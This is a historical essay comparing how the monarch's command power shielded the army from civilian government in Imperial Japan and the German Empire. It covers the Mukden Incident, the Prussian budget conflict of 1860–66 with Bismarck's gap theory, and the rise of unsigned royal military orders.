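# Constitutional independence of military command in Imperial Japan and Wilhelmine Germany

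## Two armies that answered to the monarch

In the German Empire (1871 to 1918) and in Japan under its first constitution (1889 to 1945), the army and navy answered to the monarch. Both countries had a civilian government and an elected chamber that voted on laws and money, but neither the government nor the chamber could give military orders. Japan's constitution gave the emperor the power to command the forces, known as supreme command (*tōsuiken*). Under the doctrine of the independence of supreme command, the cabinet neither advised him on the use of this power nor answered for the results. The King of Prussia, who was also German emperor, had a similar power, the command prerogative (*Kommandogewalt*), which let him give military orders without a minister's signature.

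The limits of the Japanese government's authority became clear at Mukden, now Shenyang, in Manchuria on the night of 18 September 1931. According to the National Diet Library's *Manchurian Incident of 1931*, officers of the Kwantung Army, the Japanese garrison in southern Manchuria, blew up a short stretch of a Japanese-run railway. They blamed the Chinese and attacked. Morishima, a Japanese consular official, hurried to the army's local office and urged the officers there to negotiate. Colonel Itagaki Seishirō asked whether the consulate intended to interfere with the right of military command, according to IMTFE's *Japanese Aggression Against China*, a chapter from the judgment of the Allied tribunal that tried Japan's wartime leaders. A major then drew his sword and said he would kill anyone who tried. The next day the cabinet in Tokyo resolved to keep the fighting from spreading, and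 the emperor agreed, but the Kwantung Army kept advancing.

### Command matters, countersignature and direct access

Itagaki was relying on a distinction that officers in both empires used. Command matters were orders to troops, such as where to march and whom to attack, and the monarch and his officers kept these to themselves. Ministers and parliament had a share in administrative matters, which were budget, organization and law. The same crisis involved both. On 21 September 1931 a brigade of 4,000 men crossed the Yalu River from Korea, then Japanese territory, into Manchuria. Ordering the crossing was a command matter, and the regulations required the emperor's sanction, which the army did not have. Paying for it was an administrative matter. IMTFE found that the cabinet agreed on 22 September to cover the expense, and the emperor sanctioned the crossing afterwards.

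The two were never clearly separated. The number of ships in a navy is a budget question, but it also determines what an admiral can do in a war, so both sides could claim authority over it.

A countersignature is a minister's signature on a monarch's order, by which the minister takes responsibility for it. Where the law places the monarch beyond blame, the countersignature determines who must answer for a bad order. The Japanese constitution was itself countersigned. In Itō Miyoji's English translation, the National Diet Library's *The Constitution of the Empire of Japan*, the emperor's signature and seal of 11 February 1889 stand above the names of the prime minister, the president of the Privy Council (the emperor's advisory body) and eight other ministers. In Germany, the emperor could not declare war unless the chancellor countersigned. But an order to troops carried no minister's name,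 so parliament had nobody to question about it.

Direct access (German *Immediatrecht*, Japanese *iaku jōsō*) is an officer's right to report to the monarch without going through a minister. Ordinarily, a chief of staff used it to brief his sovereign on operations and obtain approval, but officers could also use it to put pressure on the monarch. On 12 July 1917 Paul von Hindenburg and Erich Ludendorff, who by then ran the German army, threatened to resign unless the emperor dismissed Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg. Bethmann Hollweg offered his resignation the same day and was out of office the next.

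### The German state

The German Empire's constitution passed on 16 April 1871 and took effect on 4 May. *Constitution of the German Empire (April 16, 1871)*, an edition from the archive German History in Documents and Images (GHDI), describes it as a mixture of monarchical and democratic elements. According to Leipzig University's *Die preußischen Verfassungen vom 5. Januar 1848 und vom 31. Januar 1850*, the Prussian constitutions had already made the king the sole executive, free of political or legal accountability, and given him command of the army.

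The emperor alone appointed the chancellor, who headed the imperial government and instructed the state secretaries who ran its departments. The chancellor did not legally need a majority in the Reichstag, the elected chamber, but he could get little done without one. The military was the one field he could hardly influence, according to *Civilian and Military Power (Germany)* (2020), an entry in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-Online.

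The Reichstag had no authority over command either, but it passed the laws on the armed forces and approved their funding. This power was real, but the Reichstag could seldom use it. Lawrence Sondhaus (2015) notes in *Civilian and Military Power* that it approved the army's funding five years at a time. The navy had even more freedom. Its governing laws required the Reichstag to replace each old warship after a fixed number of years with one of current design, so the navy could exchange ironclads as small as 3,000 tons for battleships of more than 20,000 without asking again.

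Prussia, Bavaria, Saxony and Württemberg each had their own troops and war ministry, so strictly speaking there was no German army. Prussia covered two-thirds of the country and also controlled the forces of the smaller states, so the Prussian war minister, a general, was in effect war minister for the whole country. He handled administration, while the Military Cabinet, the king's personal office, managed officers' appointments and promotions. The Prussian General Staff, a body of officers, planned and directed operations, and in wartime its chief could issue orders in the emperor's name. The navy, unlike the army, belonged to the empire as a whole and had its own admiralty and state secretary.

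Germany had no body like Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence to bring soldiers and ministers together. Coordination depended on the emperor, but within a few months of the outbreak of war in 1914, Wilhelm II was plainly not providing it, according to 1914-1918-Online.

### The Japanese state

Japan's constitution gave the emperor all rights of sovereignty and supreme command of the army and navy. It did not mention a cabinet. Each minister advised the emperor and was responsible for his own advice, so the prime minister had little legal authority over the other ministers.

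The parliament, the Diet, had an elected House of Representatives and a House of Peers made up of the imperial family, nobles and the emperor's nominees. Laws and the annual budget required its consent, with two large exceptions set out in the National Diet Library text. The Diet could not reject or reduce fixed spending based on the emperor's own powers without the government's agreement, and if it passed no budget, the government continued with the previous year's.

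The elder statesmen (*genrō*) stood above the ministers, though the constitution did not mention them. They had founded the regime that replaced the shoguns in 1868, and they informally chose prime ministers and settled disputes. As long as they were numerous and vigorous, they could make generals and ministers agree. They had no legal successors, and by 1931 only Prince Saionji Kinmochi was still alive.

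In Japan, an army minister and a navy minister sat in the cabinet, while two general staffs controlled operations and reported to the emperor. For part of the period, the ministers had to be generals or admirals on active service. According to the National Diet Library's *Crisis in Constitutional Politics*, the forces got this rule restored in 1936 and used it to stop General Ugaki Kazushige from forming a government they disliked.

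| | Germany, 1871–1918 | Japan, 1889–1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Commander of the forces | The emperor, also King of Prussia | The emperor |
| Head of government | Chancellor; the emperor alone picks him | Prime minister; for most of the period the elder statesmen pick him |
| Parliament's hold on money | Reichstag votes army funds for five years; navy laws fix the replacement of ships | Diet votes yearly but cannot cut spending based on the emperor's powers |
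| Ministers for the forces | Prussian war minister; state secretary of the Imperial Navy Office | Army minister; navy minister |
| Operations | Prussian General Staff; admiralty | Army general staff; navy general staff |
| Who can settle a dispute between forces and government | The emperor | The emperor in law, the elder statesmen in practice |

### Gekokujō and the question of cause

*Gekokujō* means "the low overcome the high". The medieval term fits the warlords of the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries who overthrew their masters. In the twentieth century it came to mean subordinates forcing their superiors to act, as at Mukden, where a colonel and fellow officers committed Japan to a war that its cabinet had not chosen.

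The historian Danny Orbach has done the most to overturn the view that Japanese soldiers simply obeyed. His *Culture of Disobedience* (2015) argues that the Japanese army was among the most disobedient in the world, and that it became so through a series of decisions "each reasonable in its own right". One of those decisions placed command outside civilian government, which may have let disobedience flourish.

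An officer who answered only to the emperor could tell a prime minister that military matters were outside his authority, and because the emperor seldom stated his wishes, the officer could claim to know them. Interviewed on the Meiji at 150 Podcast (2019), Orbach called the throne a "hazy centre", an absolute authority whose wishes anyone might interpret. The army also tried its own offenders. *Curse on This Country*, the Asian Review of Books' review of Orbach's 2017 book, stresses that commanders could therefore cover up their comrades' crimes, and repeatedly did.

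In Japan, military defiance of the government began before the law made the command independent. In the spring of 1874 the government cancelled an expedition to Taiwan, but its commander, Saigō Tsugumichi, sailed anyway, arguing that a government order could not cancel an imperial edict. His career did not suffer, and he signed the constitution of 1889 as navy minister. Japan created its independent general staff four years after the expedition, partly to keep politicians from drawing the army into more such expeditions. Orbach traces the habit of disobedience back further, to the *shishi*, the samurai radicals of the 1860s whose example taught later officers that pure motives excused it.

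Germany had a similar rule but nothing like Japan's run of coups and assassinations by junior officers. Its trouble came from senior generals, who withheld plans from the chancellor or pushed him out. Some scholars, most prominently Bernd Martin, blame the Prussian model for the Japanese military's disobedience. Orbach replied on the Meiji at 150 Podcast that Japan had copied the model incorrectly, because it presupposed a monarch who would break deadlocks, as German emperors did and Japanese emperors did not. That is probably right for the decades before 1914, but it is less convincing for 1917, when Wilhelm II broke a deadlock by giving in to his generals. Appointing officers as service ministers also explains little by itself. Sondhaus points out that the service ministers of France and Italy were almost always serving officers, yet both countries kept ultimate control in civilian hands.

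The reviewer in the Asian Review of Books raises a different objection, that blaming "structural flaws" comes close to absolving Japan's civilian leaders and the emperor, many of whom supported expansion. If the reviewer is right, a better constitution might have changed little.

Military disobedience predated the legal independence of supreme command, so the law cannot have started it. The law may still have protected it by depriving the government of the means to forbid, investigate or punish it. Testing this requires examining the separate powers involved, because "independence" was never a single rule.

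### What a charter has to settle

A charter here means the constitution, laws and standing orders that fix who commands an armed force and to whom it answers. It has to settle at least these points:

1. Who sets the army's size and budget.
2. Who signs military orders, and so whether any minister answers for them.
3. Where the general staff reports: to a minister, to the head of government or straight to the monarch.
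4. Who may be a service minister. If only a serving officer qualifies, the army can deny a cabinet its minister.
5. Who answers for soldiers' conduct towards civilians.
6. Who sees and approves the war plan, and how early.
7. Who punishes unauthorized action abroad, especially when it has succeeded and the public likes it.
8. Who punishes mutiny at home.
9. Who has the last word when forces and government disagree, and what happens if that person stays silent.

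Neither empire sat down and answered all nine at once. The answers accumulated over decades, and several were responses to a particular emergency.

### Timeline, 1850 to 1945

- **1850:** Prussia's revised constitution confirms the king's command of the army.
- **1860–1866:** King and parliament in Prussia fight over army reform and its cost.
- **1871:** The German Empire comes into being, with the Prussian king as emperor.
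- **1874:** Saigō sails to Taiwan against orders.
- **1878:** Japan takes operations away from its army ministry and gives them to a general staff.
- **1889:** The Japanese emperor promulgates the constitution. It comes into force the next year.
- **1893:** The Japanese navy gets its own independent general staff.
- **1895:** Japanese soldiers and civilians murder the queen of Korea. A military court acquits every soldier.
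- **1900:** Japan adopts the active-duty rule.
- **1913:** German troops at Zabern, in Alsace, lock up civilians, and the Reichstag protests.
- **1914:** Germany goes to war on a plan that its chancellor knows only in part.
- **1916–1918:** Hindenburg and Ludendorff dominate German policy until defeat ends the monarchy.
- **1928:** Kwantung Army officers kill the Manchurian ruler Zhang Zuolin.
- **1930:** Japan signs a naval limitation treaty in London over the objections of its navy general staff. A gunman wounds Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi, who dies the following year.
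- **1931:** The Kwantung Army stages the Mukden explosion and begins to occupy Manchuria.
- **1932:** Naval officers assassinate Prime Minister Inukai Tsuyoshi. No party politician leads another cabinet before 1945.
- **1936:** Junior officers lead about 1,400 soldiers into central Tokyo and kill several leading statesmen. The emperor insists on suppressing them.
- **1937:** The army blocks Ugaki in January. Full-scale war with China begins in July.
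- **1941:** Japan attacks the United States and Britain.
- **1945:** Japan surrenders and disbands its forces.

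## Who sets the army's size and budget: Prussia, 1860 to 1866

Between 1860 and 1866, before the German Empire existed, Prussia's king and parliament disputed who decided the army's size. The constitution of 1850 gave the king command of the army and parliament a share in making the budget, but nobody had settled what would happen if the king wanted regiments that parliament refused to pay for.

The parliament, the Landtag, had a House of Lords, whose members the king appointed for life, and an elected lower house. The voting system favoured the rich. According to Universität Leipzig's *Die revidierte Verfassung des preußischen Staats vom 31. Januar 1850*, voters fell into three classes by how much tax they paid, and each class chose a third of the electors, who then chose the deputies. The system still produced liberal majorities from the late 1850s.

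### Roon's reform

William I ruled as regent for his incapacitated brother from 1858 and became king in January 1861. He had spent his life in the army and had long wanted to enlarge it. In 1859 he made General Albrecht von Roon minister of war for this purpose. Prussia still conscripted under a law of 1814. Its population had since grown from ten million to eighteen million, but the army had stayed the same size. Anderson (1954), in *The Social and Political Conflict in Prussia 1858-1864*, sets out what the government proposed in 1860:

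| | Before | Under the reform |
|---|---|---|
| Recruits a year | 40,000 | 63,000 |
| Share of liable men called up | 26% | 40% |
| Active service in the infantry | Three years in law, two in practice from 1833 to 1853 | Three years, permanently |
| Total liability | 19 years | 16 years |
| Youngest three year groups of the militia | In their own battalions | In the regular army |
| Army spending | 32.3 million thalers (1859) | 40.4 million thalers (1861) |

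The militia, or Landwehr, consisted of men who had finished their active service. The younger ones marched with the regular army when it mobilized, but in their own battalions and under their own officers. Roon wanted to put the youngest men under regular officers and keep the older ones at home on garrison duty. This had a military advantage, because the army would no longer have to send fathers to the front whenever it mobilized.

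EBSCO's *Bismarck Becomes Prussia's Minister-President* puts the resulting fighting force at 371,000 men. The liberals doubted that the gain was worth the money. By their count, Prussia could now mobilize 353,000 men at once, up from 344,000.

### Why the liberals objected

Most liberals wanted universal conscription, and they did not oppose a larger intake. They complained about the cost, and each side in that argument chose a starting year that suited its case. The liberals put the cost at 14 million thalers a year more than in 1850. The government replied that the army's share of public spending had fallen from 38% in 1820 to 29% in 1861.

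Three-year service and the weakening of the Landwehr mattered more to them, because both affected whom the soldiers would obey. William admitted that a peasant could learn the drill in a few months, but wrote that a recruit acquired "the spirit of the caste without which an army cannot exist" only in the third year. He cited the revolution of 1848–49, when the guards and the cavalry, who served three years, stayed loyal while some line infantry regiments wavered. This is weak evidence, since the guards and cavalry probably differed from the line infantry in more than length of service.

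Roon's complaint about the Landwehr was also political. He argued that militiamen had their minds on their farms or workshops and, now that Prussia had a constitution, could also vote. The government therefore had to consider how armed citizens would react to its policies.

The liberals valued the Landwehr for much the same reason. They saw it as the people's army that had beaten Napoleon, and its junior officers were mostly middle class. In 1853 nobles made up 23% of its second lieutenants. In the regular army they made up more than 90% of the generals and about 70% of the infantry officers. Roon's plan would move soldiers from the command of Landwehr officers to that of regular army officers.

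Experience supported the liberals on the length of service. Prussia had managed with two years for two decades, and many of the militiamen who fought Napoleon had drilled for only weeks or months. Roon himself was willing to accept two years, but William was not. Otto von Bismarck, the conservative who later took over the government, would also have accepted two years, although he added that he would support the king even if the king wanted ten.

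Anderson, who plainly sympathizes with the liberals, thinks they would have accepted the reform even on William's terms if he had offered something in return, such as reform of the House of Lords or of local government, but William offered them very little.

### From provisional grants to refusal

William began the reorganization without waiting for a law, during the mobilization of 1859, when Austria was at war in Italy. The lower house did not finish examining the bill in 1860, so it granted the money provisionally and stated that it had not yet accepted the reform. Roon went on creating regiments as though the house had accepted it. In 1861 the government changed its argument and claimed that no new law was necessary, because the law of 1814 let the size of the army vary with the state's circumstances. The deputies made a second provisional grant, by a majority so small that it depended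 on the ministers' own votes.

Anderson blames both sides for this. The ministers were not honest about their intention to make the reform permanent. But the deputies knew what the king wanted, and Anderson thinks it was hardly fair of them to fund the new regiments twice and then suddenly refuse. Each provisional grant also made the regiments harder to abolish, because they now had officers and men.

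The next election brought in the German Progressive Party, a new and more aggressive liberal group. Early in 1862 the deputies demanded a budget broken down into smaller items, because voting money in large blocks let the government pay for the regiments with funds meant for something else. William dissolved the house and replaced his liberal ministers with conservatives, but the voters then elected even more liberals.

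In September 1862 a commission of the lower house recommended cutting all the money for the reorganization. A few liberals, including Karl Twesten, tried to avoid a break by offering to approve the new regiments in return for a two-year term of service. Roon hinted that he might agree, but William refused and threatened to abdicate, so Roon rejected the offer. The deputies then voted overwhelmingly to cut the money. The government had already spent most of it, so obeying the vote would have meant disbanding units that already existed.

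William distrusted Bismarck but made him minister-president, the head of the Prussian government. Lerman argues in *Precarious Power* that William chose him because Bismarck, unlike other senior officials, was willing to govern unconstitutionally to save the reform.

### The gap theory

Bismarck needed a legal argument for spending money that the deputies had refused. He gave an early version to the budget committee on 30 September 1862, in the speech known for the phrase "iron and blood". In *Excerpts from Bismarck’s “Blood and Iron” Speech*, he maintains that if no budget comes about there is a *tabula rasa*, a blank slate, and that the constitution offers no way out. The House of Lords then rejected the deputies' budget and passed the government's original one, which left Prussia with no budget that both houses had approved. In January 1863 Bismarck set out the full argument, now known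 as the gap theory:

1. Article 99 of the constitution requires a budget every year, fixed by a law.
2. Under Article 62, a law needs the agreement of the king and both houses.
3. Each of the three may therefore refuse a budget.
4. The constitution does not specify who must give way, so they have to compromise.
5. If one of them refuses to compromise, the matter becomes a question of power. The state cannot stand still, so whoever holds power carries on.

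In practice this meant the king, who had the officials and the army.

The first three steps are sound, and the liberals had no article that gave the lower house the last word. The argument fails at the fifth step. Article 99 required all spending to be in a budget fixed by law, so the obvious conclusion is that the government may not spend without such a law. The lack of a rule for deadlock does not amount to permission. The liberal deputy von Unruh made this argument. The government did have a good case for collecting taxes, because another article kept existing taxes in force until a law changed them.

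Bismarck's reading also made the three vetoes very unequal. Because the crown could carry on after a deadlock, it lost nothing by refusing a budget, and the deputies could gain nothing by refusing one. Bismarck conceded that in theory the crown could block a budget over any trifle, but answered that it had not abused this right in fourteen years. Twesten objected that the government could go on spending without an approved budget until some catastrophe stopped it.

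The liberal reading was awkward too, because judges and soldiers would go unpaid whenever the king and deputies disagreed on the budget. Bismarck could not have pleaded necessity if the constitution had provided for such a deadlock, as Japan's later constitution did by keeping the previous year's budget in force. Japan's rule would probably have stopped the Prussian army from growing further, but it might not have removed regiments that two provisional grants had already paid for.

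No court could decide between the two readings. Article 61 allowed either house to impeach ministers for violating the constitution, but Universität Leipzig points out that neither house could do so because the law needed to put the article into effect did not exist. The jurist and deputy Rudolf von Gneist called this missing law the constitution's only gap. In April 1863 Bismarck rejected a proposal to let the courts rule on constitutional questions.

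William's better argument concerned the army rather than the budget. In a letter of August 1862 he asked whether the constitution prescribed the number of battalions, recruits or horses. It did not, and he thought such things were for him to decide. Gneist later recalled that William accepted that changing the length of service required a law, but thought he could increase the number of units by his own order, because this was mere organization within an administrative branch. In the debate of January 1863 Gneist answered that commanding an army is different from making the law about it. He argued that the crown could not almost double the standing army by decree, or create officers' posts that the deputies had refused to fund.

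### Four years without a lawful budget

The government went on collecting taxes and spending them as it saw fit. The deputies complained to the king, who replied that he had approved his ministers' actions himself. In London, The Spectator's *The Prussian "Grand Remonstrance"* took its title from the list of grievances that the English Parliament drew up against Charles I in 1641. William also had Charles's fate in mind, and Bismarck thought of Charles's minister Strafford, whom Parliament had executed.

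The government also put pressure on its opponents. In June 1863 it restricted the press by decree. A liberal deputy later estimated that the government had transferred or dismissed more than a thousand officials over the whole conflict. Voters still returned a liberal majority in the autumn of 1863.

This changed nothing because, as the historian and deputy Heinrich von Sybel explained in a letter to a colleague, the government had money, soldiers and an old bureaucracy, and the deputies had no physical means of resisting. He expected the regime to last until the army sided with the constitution or lost a war, unless the ruling circle split. The liberals ruled out revolution, and apart from some people around Essen, Prussians kept paying their taxes. At the end of 1863 the deputies refused a loan for a war with Denmark, but Prussia fought the war anyway and won.

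The deputies could control the budget only if officials stopped paying out money when the law required them to, but Prussian officials followed the ministers' orders instead.

### Victory and indemnity

In July 1866 the reformed army defeated Austria at Königgrätz. Less than two months later Bismarck asked the Landtag for an indemnity, a law that retroactively approves what a government has done without proper authority. He did not apologize, and in *Bismarck’s Parliamentary Speech on the Prussian Indemnity Bill*, given on 1 September, he said that neither side had convinced the other in four years and that states would rarely make peace if one of them had to admit fault first.

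The deputies passed the bill by a large majority, and it became law on 14 September. The law treated the spending of 1862 to 1865 as if a lawful budget had covered it. It also authorized spending of up to 154 million thalers for 1866 and required the government to present accounts for 1866–67.

Anderson regards the outcome as a defeat that the liberals accepted because they badly wanted German unification. Much of the evidence supports him. The new regiments and three-year service survived, and the Landwehr did not regain its old place. The indemnity law did not create a way to impeach ministers or forbid the government to spend without an approved budget again.

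There is also a reasonable case for calling it a compromise. Bismarck told the deputies that his position was stronger than it had been years before, but still asked for their approval. If he had been right about the gap, he would not have needed it. The law's "as if" wording amounts to an admission that there had been no lawful budget. Some liberals also got what they had asked for. In May 1861 the deputy von Carlowitz had offered to vote for the army's money if Prussia took the lead in unifying Germany, and by 1866 it was doing so.

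The two sides compromised on the budget, since the government again accepted that it needed parliament's consent. But William got almost everything he wanted on the army's size and character.

Success also led many Germans to believe that the army had laid the foundations of the Empire by standing firm against parliament. *The Prussian Army from Reform to War* (2013) questions this view, finding that although the reform helped win the wars, the reformers had only general ideas about strengthening Prussia within Germany and the monarchy at home. If so, it is unfair to blame the deputies of 1862 for not foreseeing the reform's results, since the king and Roon could not foresee them either.

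### Army budgets for seven and five years

The Empire avoided another such conflict by making the vote less frequent. From 1874 the Reichstag fixed the army's peacetime strength for seven years at a time, and from 1893 it did so for five. Until 1888 a Reichstag sat for at most three years, so a deputy could serve a full term without voting on the size of the army. The generals could plan ahead, and the government did not risk a repeat of 1862 every year. The deputies kept their power over money, but between these votes they could not easily use the army's size to bargain over anything else.

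The vote also gave them little influence over what happened inside the army. Wiens (2023), in *The Imperial German Army Between Kaiser and King*, describes how the emperors took advantage of the Reichstag's limited powers to keep appointments and military justice away from civilians. An 1861 order had already let the king issue command orders without a minister's countersignature.

Parliament may not have been the main check on the army's growth. Wiens summarizes the work of the historian Stig Förster, who found a split among officers in the decades before 1914. The General Staff demanded large increases, while conservative officers in the Prussian war ministry preferred better training and equipment. The historian Oliver Stein gives more weight to political considerations. If Förster is right, the army's size depended heavily on this dispute among officers, even though the Reichstag voted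 the money.

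## Who signs military orders: Germany, 1850 to 1914

The Prussian constitution of 1850 seemed to require a minister's signature on the king's orders to the army, an issue separate from the budget conflict over how many soldiers he could have. Under Article 44, in the text that Majer and Hunziker reprint, every act of government by the king needed a minister's countersignature to be valid, with no exception for the army. Yet by the time Wilhelm II came to the throne in 1888, the monarch was appointing generals, moving regiments and disciplining officers on his signature alone.

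### What the constitutions required

Article 46 of the Prussian constitution gave the king command of the army, and Article 47 let him fill all posts in the army and the rest of the state service unless a law provided otherwise. Deputies and officials swore to observe the constitution, but Article 108 exempted the army from this oath. Soldiers swore obedience to the king, so an officer who received an order without a minister's signature had no sworn duty to ask whether it was constitutional.

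The German Empire's constitution of 1871 had more articles on the armed forces, but it left the same gap:

| Article | Provision |
|---|---|
| 17 | The emperor's orders and decrees need the chancellor's countersignature, by which the chancellor takes responsibility |
| 53 | The emperor commands the navy, organizes it and appoints its officers |
| 60 | From 1872, legislation fixes the army's peacetime strength |
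| 61 | Prussian military law applies throughout the empire |
| 62 | The states pay 225 thalers a year for each soldier, and the budget law decides how to spend the money |
| 63 | The emperor commands the whole army in peace and war, and sets the strength and organization of the contingents that the states supply |
| 64 | All German troops swear to obey the emperor unconditionally, and he appoints the highest commanders |

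Article 17 made no exception for military orders. Articles 60 and 63 overlapped, since Article 60 left the army's strength to legislation and Article 63 left the strength of its parts to the emperor. They were compatible if the law fixed the total and the emperor divided it, but an ambitious emperor could interpret Article 63 as giving him more power than that.

The Reichstag could not resolve this on its own. According to GHDI's text, Prussia had 17 of the 58 votes in the Federal Council, which represented the states' governments, and 14 votes were enough to block a constitutional amendment. Article 5 also let Prussia defeat any bill on military or naval affairs by voting to keep the existing arrangements. The Prussian government took its instructions from the king, so he could veto any limit on his command.

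### The argument for unsigned orders

The crown's argument depended on the words "acts of government" in Article 44. The crown held that the king governed through ministers but commanded as a soldier, as his ancestors had done long before Prussia had a constitution. Because command had its own article, the crown reasoned, an order to troops was not an act of government and needed no minister's signature. The army also swore no oath to the constitution, which supported this reading by suggesting that the army stood partly outside it.

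This argument is fairly persuasive for an order to march, but much less so for an appointment. Article 47 covered military and civilian posts in a single sentence, and civilian appointments needed a countersignature. A power was also not exempt from countersignature just because it had a separate article. Another article gave the monarch the right to declare war, which is surely a military decision, but in the empire he could not do so without the chancellor's signature.

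In January 1861, within weeks of becoming king, William I put the command prerogative into practice without waiting for the lawyers to agree. He issued a cabinet order, a written decision from the king himself, stating that orders on military service and personnel would carry no countersignature. Orders affecting the budget or the army's administration would still need the war minister's countersignature. The king thus decided for himself how far his exemption went, just as his quarrel with the deputies over the new regiments was getting worse.

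Anyone who thought this unconstitutional could do little about it. Article 106 let only the two chambers, not courts or officials, examine whether a published royal decree was valid. In practice, the chambers could not impeach ministers, and if no minister had signed an order, there was none to impeach for it.

The empire inherited the arrangement. According to Mombauer's *Helmuth von Moltke and the Origins of the First World War*, Wilhelm II alone decided on officers' appointments and promotions, training, discipline and the use of troops, but he needed the signature of the chancellor or the Prussian war minister for decisions on the army's size, equipment and supplies. In the spring of 1917, the Reichstag's constitutional committee voted to require a minister's countersignature for officers' appointments as well. In October 1918, according to the Reichstagsprotokolle, deputies moved to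 write the chancellor's countersignature into the constitution.

### A general and his barracks

Suppose that in 1910 a Prussian army corps needs a new commander and new barracks.

| | Appointing the commander | Paying for the barracks |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposes | The Military Cabinet suggests a general | The war minister decides whether to ask for the money |
| Who must agree | Nobody | The Federal Council and the Reichstag, which pass the budget as a law |
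| First signature | The emperor | The emperor |
| Second signature | None | The chancellor on the law; the chancellor or war minister on the orders that carry it out |
| Who answers for it in the Reichstag | Nobody | The chancellor and the war minister |

Building a barracks required far more people's agreement than appointing a general, although the choice of general mattered more. A corps commander trained his troops largely as he saw fit and answered only to the king. Mombauer argues that these commanders, rather than the General Staff, determined how the German army fought. The Reichstag funded the commander's salary and could have refused to fund another corps, but it had no say in who led one.

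### The Military Cabinet leaves the ministry

The Military Cabinet, which prepared the unsigned orders, began as the War Ministry's department for personal matters. It handled officers' careers and business that concerned the king directly. While it belonged to the ministry, the minister could at least claim authority over it, but General Edwin von Manteuffel, its chief from 1857 to 1865, dealt with the king in person and did not behave like a subordinate. The cabinet became formally independent under General Emil von Albedyll, who ran it from the early 1870s until 1888. In 1883 it left the ministry and from then on answered only to the monarch.

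The Military Cabinet was a small office, at one point just a chief and seven officers. Its influence came from its closeness to the emperor. The chief travelled with him and sat in on other officers' audiences. The historian Rudolf Schmidt-Bückeburg published a timetable of these audiences, and most of them went to men who did not answer to parliament. Critics called the cabinet a shadow government, partly because the constitution made no provision for it. The constitutional historian Ernst Rudolf Huber thought its influence grew because nobody had ever defined its role, so it could claim a say in anything.

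The Military Cabinet had no authority over operations, but it influenced them through its control of appointments. The General Staff could plan a campaign but could not choose the generals who would lead it. Georg von Waldersee, a General Staff officer, complained after the war that the Military Cabinet had often opposed the suggestions of Helmuth von Moltke the younger, chief of the General Staff from 1906 to 1914. He said Moltke stopped trusting the Cabinet and kept things secret from it. Waldersee was defending his former chief and may have exaggerated, but Mombauer also finds that the two offices clashed over who should lead the German armies in 1914.

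### Who could see the emperor

In the empire's early years, the war minister and the generals commanding army corps had direct access to the monarch. The chief of the General Staff was nominally the minister's subordinate. During the war of 1866 he had gained authority to send orders directly to the troops, but he did not get a permanent right to report to the monarch until 1883. The war minister therefore lost formal authority over both the Military Cabinet and the General Staff that year.

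Wilhelm II gave the right of direct access to many more officers. By 1914 the army had 25 corps, 19 of them Prussian. The right had more than 23 holders in the army, including the 19 Prussian corps commanders, the war minister, the president of the Imperial Military Court, and the chiefs of the General Staff and the Military Cabinet. The navy had about as many posts with direct access as the army.

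The navy had so many because the emperor had deliberately broken up its leadership. A single Admiralty handled both command and administration until 1889, when Wilhelm replaced it with a High Command, a Navy Office for administration and a Naval Cabinet modelled on the army's. Leo von Caprivi, the general who ran the old Admiralty and later became chancellor, thought the division a fateful mistake and resigned when he could not prevent it. In 1899 Wilhelm abolished the High Command. He wrote that he had decided to command the navy in person and wanted no "central institution of command" between himself and its separate leaders.

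The right of audience was much more useful to some officers than to others. The elder Moltke, who led the General Staff in the wars of unification, seldom used it, but his deputy, Count Alfred von Waldersee, arranged regular audiences whenever Moltke was out of Berlin. Waldersee was a friend of Wilhelm II and saw him alone after succeeding Moltke in 1888. Waldersee's successor, Count Alfred von Schlieffen, was not a friend and apparently always had to share his audiences with the war minister and the chief of the Military Cabinet. The younger Moltke was a friend and, like Waldersee, saw the emperor alone. Mombauer concludes that an officer's standing with Wilhelm mattered more than his post.

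Some of the emperor's advisers, such as his aides-de-camp, had no large office. He saw the aides almost daily, and many also served as military attachés or diplomats. They reported to him without going through the Foreign Office, and he decided whether to tell the chancellor or the war minister what he had heard. Friedrich von Holstein, a senior official in the Foreign Office, compared them to "an organized secondary government".

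### In defence of the system

The best evidence for the system was the elder Moltke's experience. Before 1866 he complained that the ministry would demand his opinion on important matters without warning and at other times not tell him what it had already decided, so he had to rely on private letters to stay informed. Once he could give orders directly and only had to inform the minister, Prussia won the war of 1866 quickly. Secrecy was another reason for the system, because a minister who had countersigned an order would have to be ready to explain it in the Reichstag, which sat in public.

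Speed and secrecy justify exempting wartime operations from the need for a second signature, but they do not explain why the emperor should appoint a corps commander in peacetime without one. Such appointments were rarely urgent and did not stay secret.

The better argument for keeping ministers out of appointments was that it kept party politics out of the officer corps. An officer who owed his promotion to a minister might cultivate the minister's party, while one who owed it to the crown could think of himself as serving something more permanent. Erich von Manstein, who served in the imperial army and later became a field marshal, wrote in his memoirs, "One did not serve Wilhelm II, one served the King." Karl von Einem, war minister from 1903 to 1909, recalled that officers regretted Bismarck's dismissal in 1890 but would never have said so publicly.

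This loyalty probably helped protect Germany from military coups. It also discouraged officers from telling the emperor when he was wrong, and those who did risked their careers. After Waldersee criticized Wilhelm's performance at the 1890 manoeuvres, the emperor removed him from the General Staff and sent him to command a corps.

Many Prussians partly blamed their defeat by Napoleon in 1806 on the division of military authority among rival offices. The reformer Gerhard von Scharnhorst created the War Ministry to combine these offices. By the 1880s the crown had largely undone his work, so the system was not an old Prussian tradition that the crown was merely preserving.

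### The war minister's position

The war minister had to defend the army in the Reichstag although he controlled only part of it. Deputies could question him about a promotion that the Military Cabinet had handled or a punishment that was a command matter. He had often had no part in the decision, so he was not always being evasive when he said little.

The war minister was the only Prussian soldier who owed obedience to both the king and the constitution, and these duties could conflict. He had sworn as a general to obey the king, but as a minister he had to object to unconstitutional orders. If the king insisted on such an order, the minister could only resign.

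Germany could have given the war minister more authority by making the post an imperial one, but nobody with the power to do so wanted to. Wilhelm preferred a Prussian minister, who was also a Prussian general under oath to him. Bismarck had feared that an imperial minister would rival the chancellor. Bavaria, Saxony and Württemberg had their own war ministers and would not have accepted a superior in Berlin.

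The minister still had some power, because the General Staff told him how many men it wanted but he decided how many to request from the Reichstag. This gave the other offices a reason to weaken him. In 1889 Waldersee helped install General Julius von Verdy du Vernois as minister, after making sure that he would not resist a reduction in the ministry's powers. Verdy soon objected anyway, in one case when the emperor, without consulting him or the chancellor, moved an infantry brigade to Berlin to deal with unrest. Wilhelm replaced Verdy in October 1890. By then even Waldersee worried that the ministry had become too weak, because the emperor seemed to want to be his own chief of staff.

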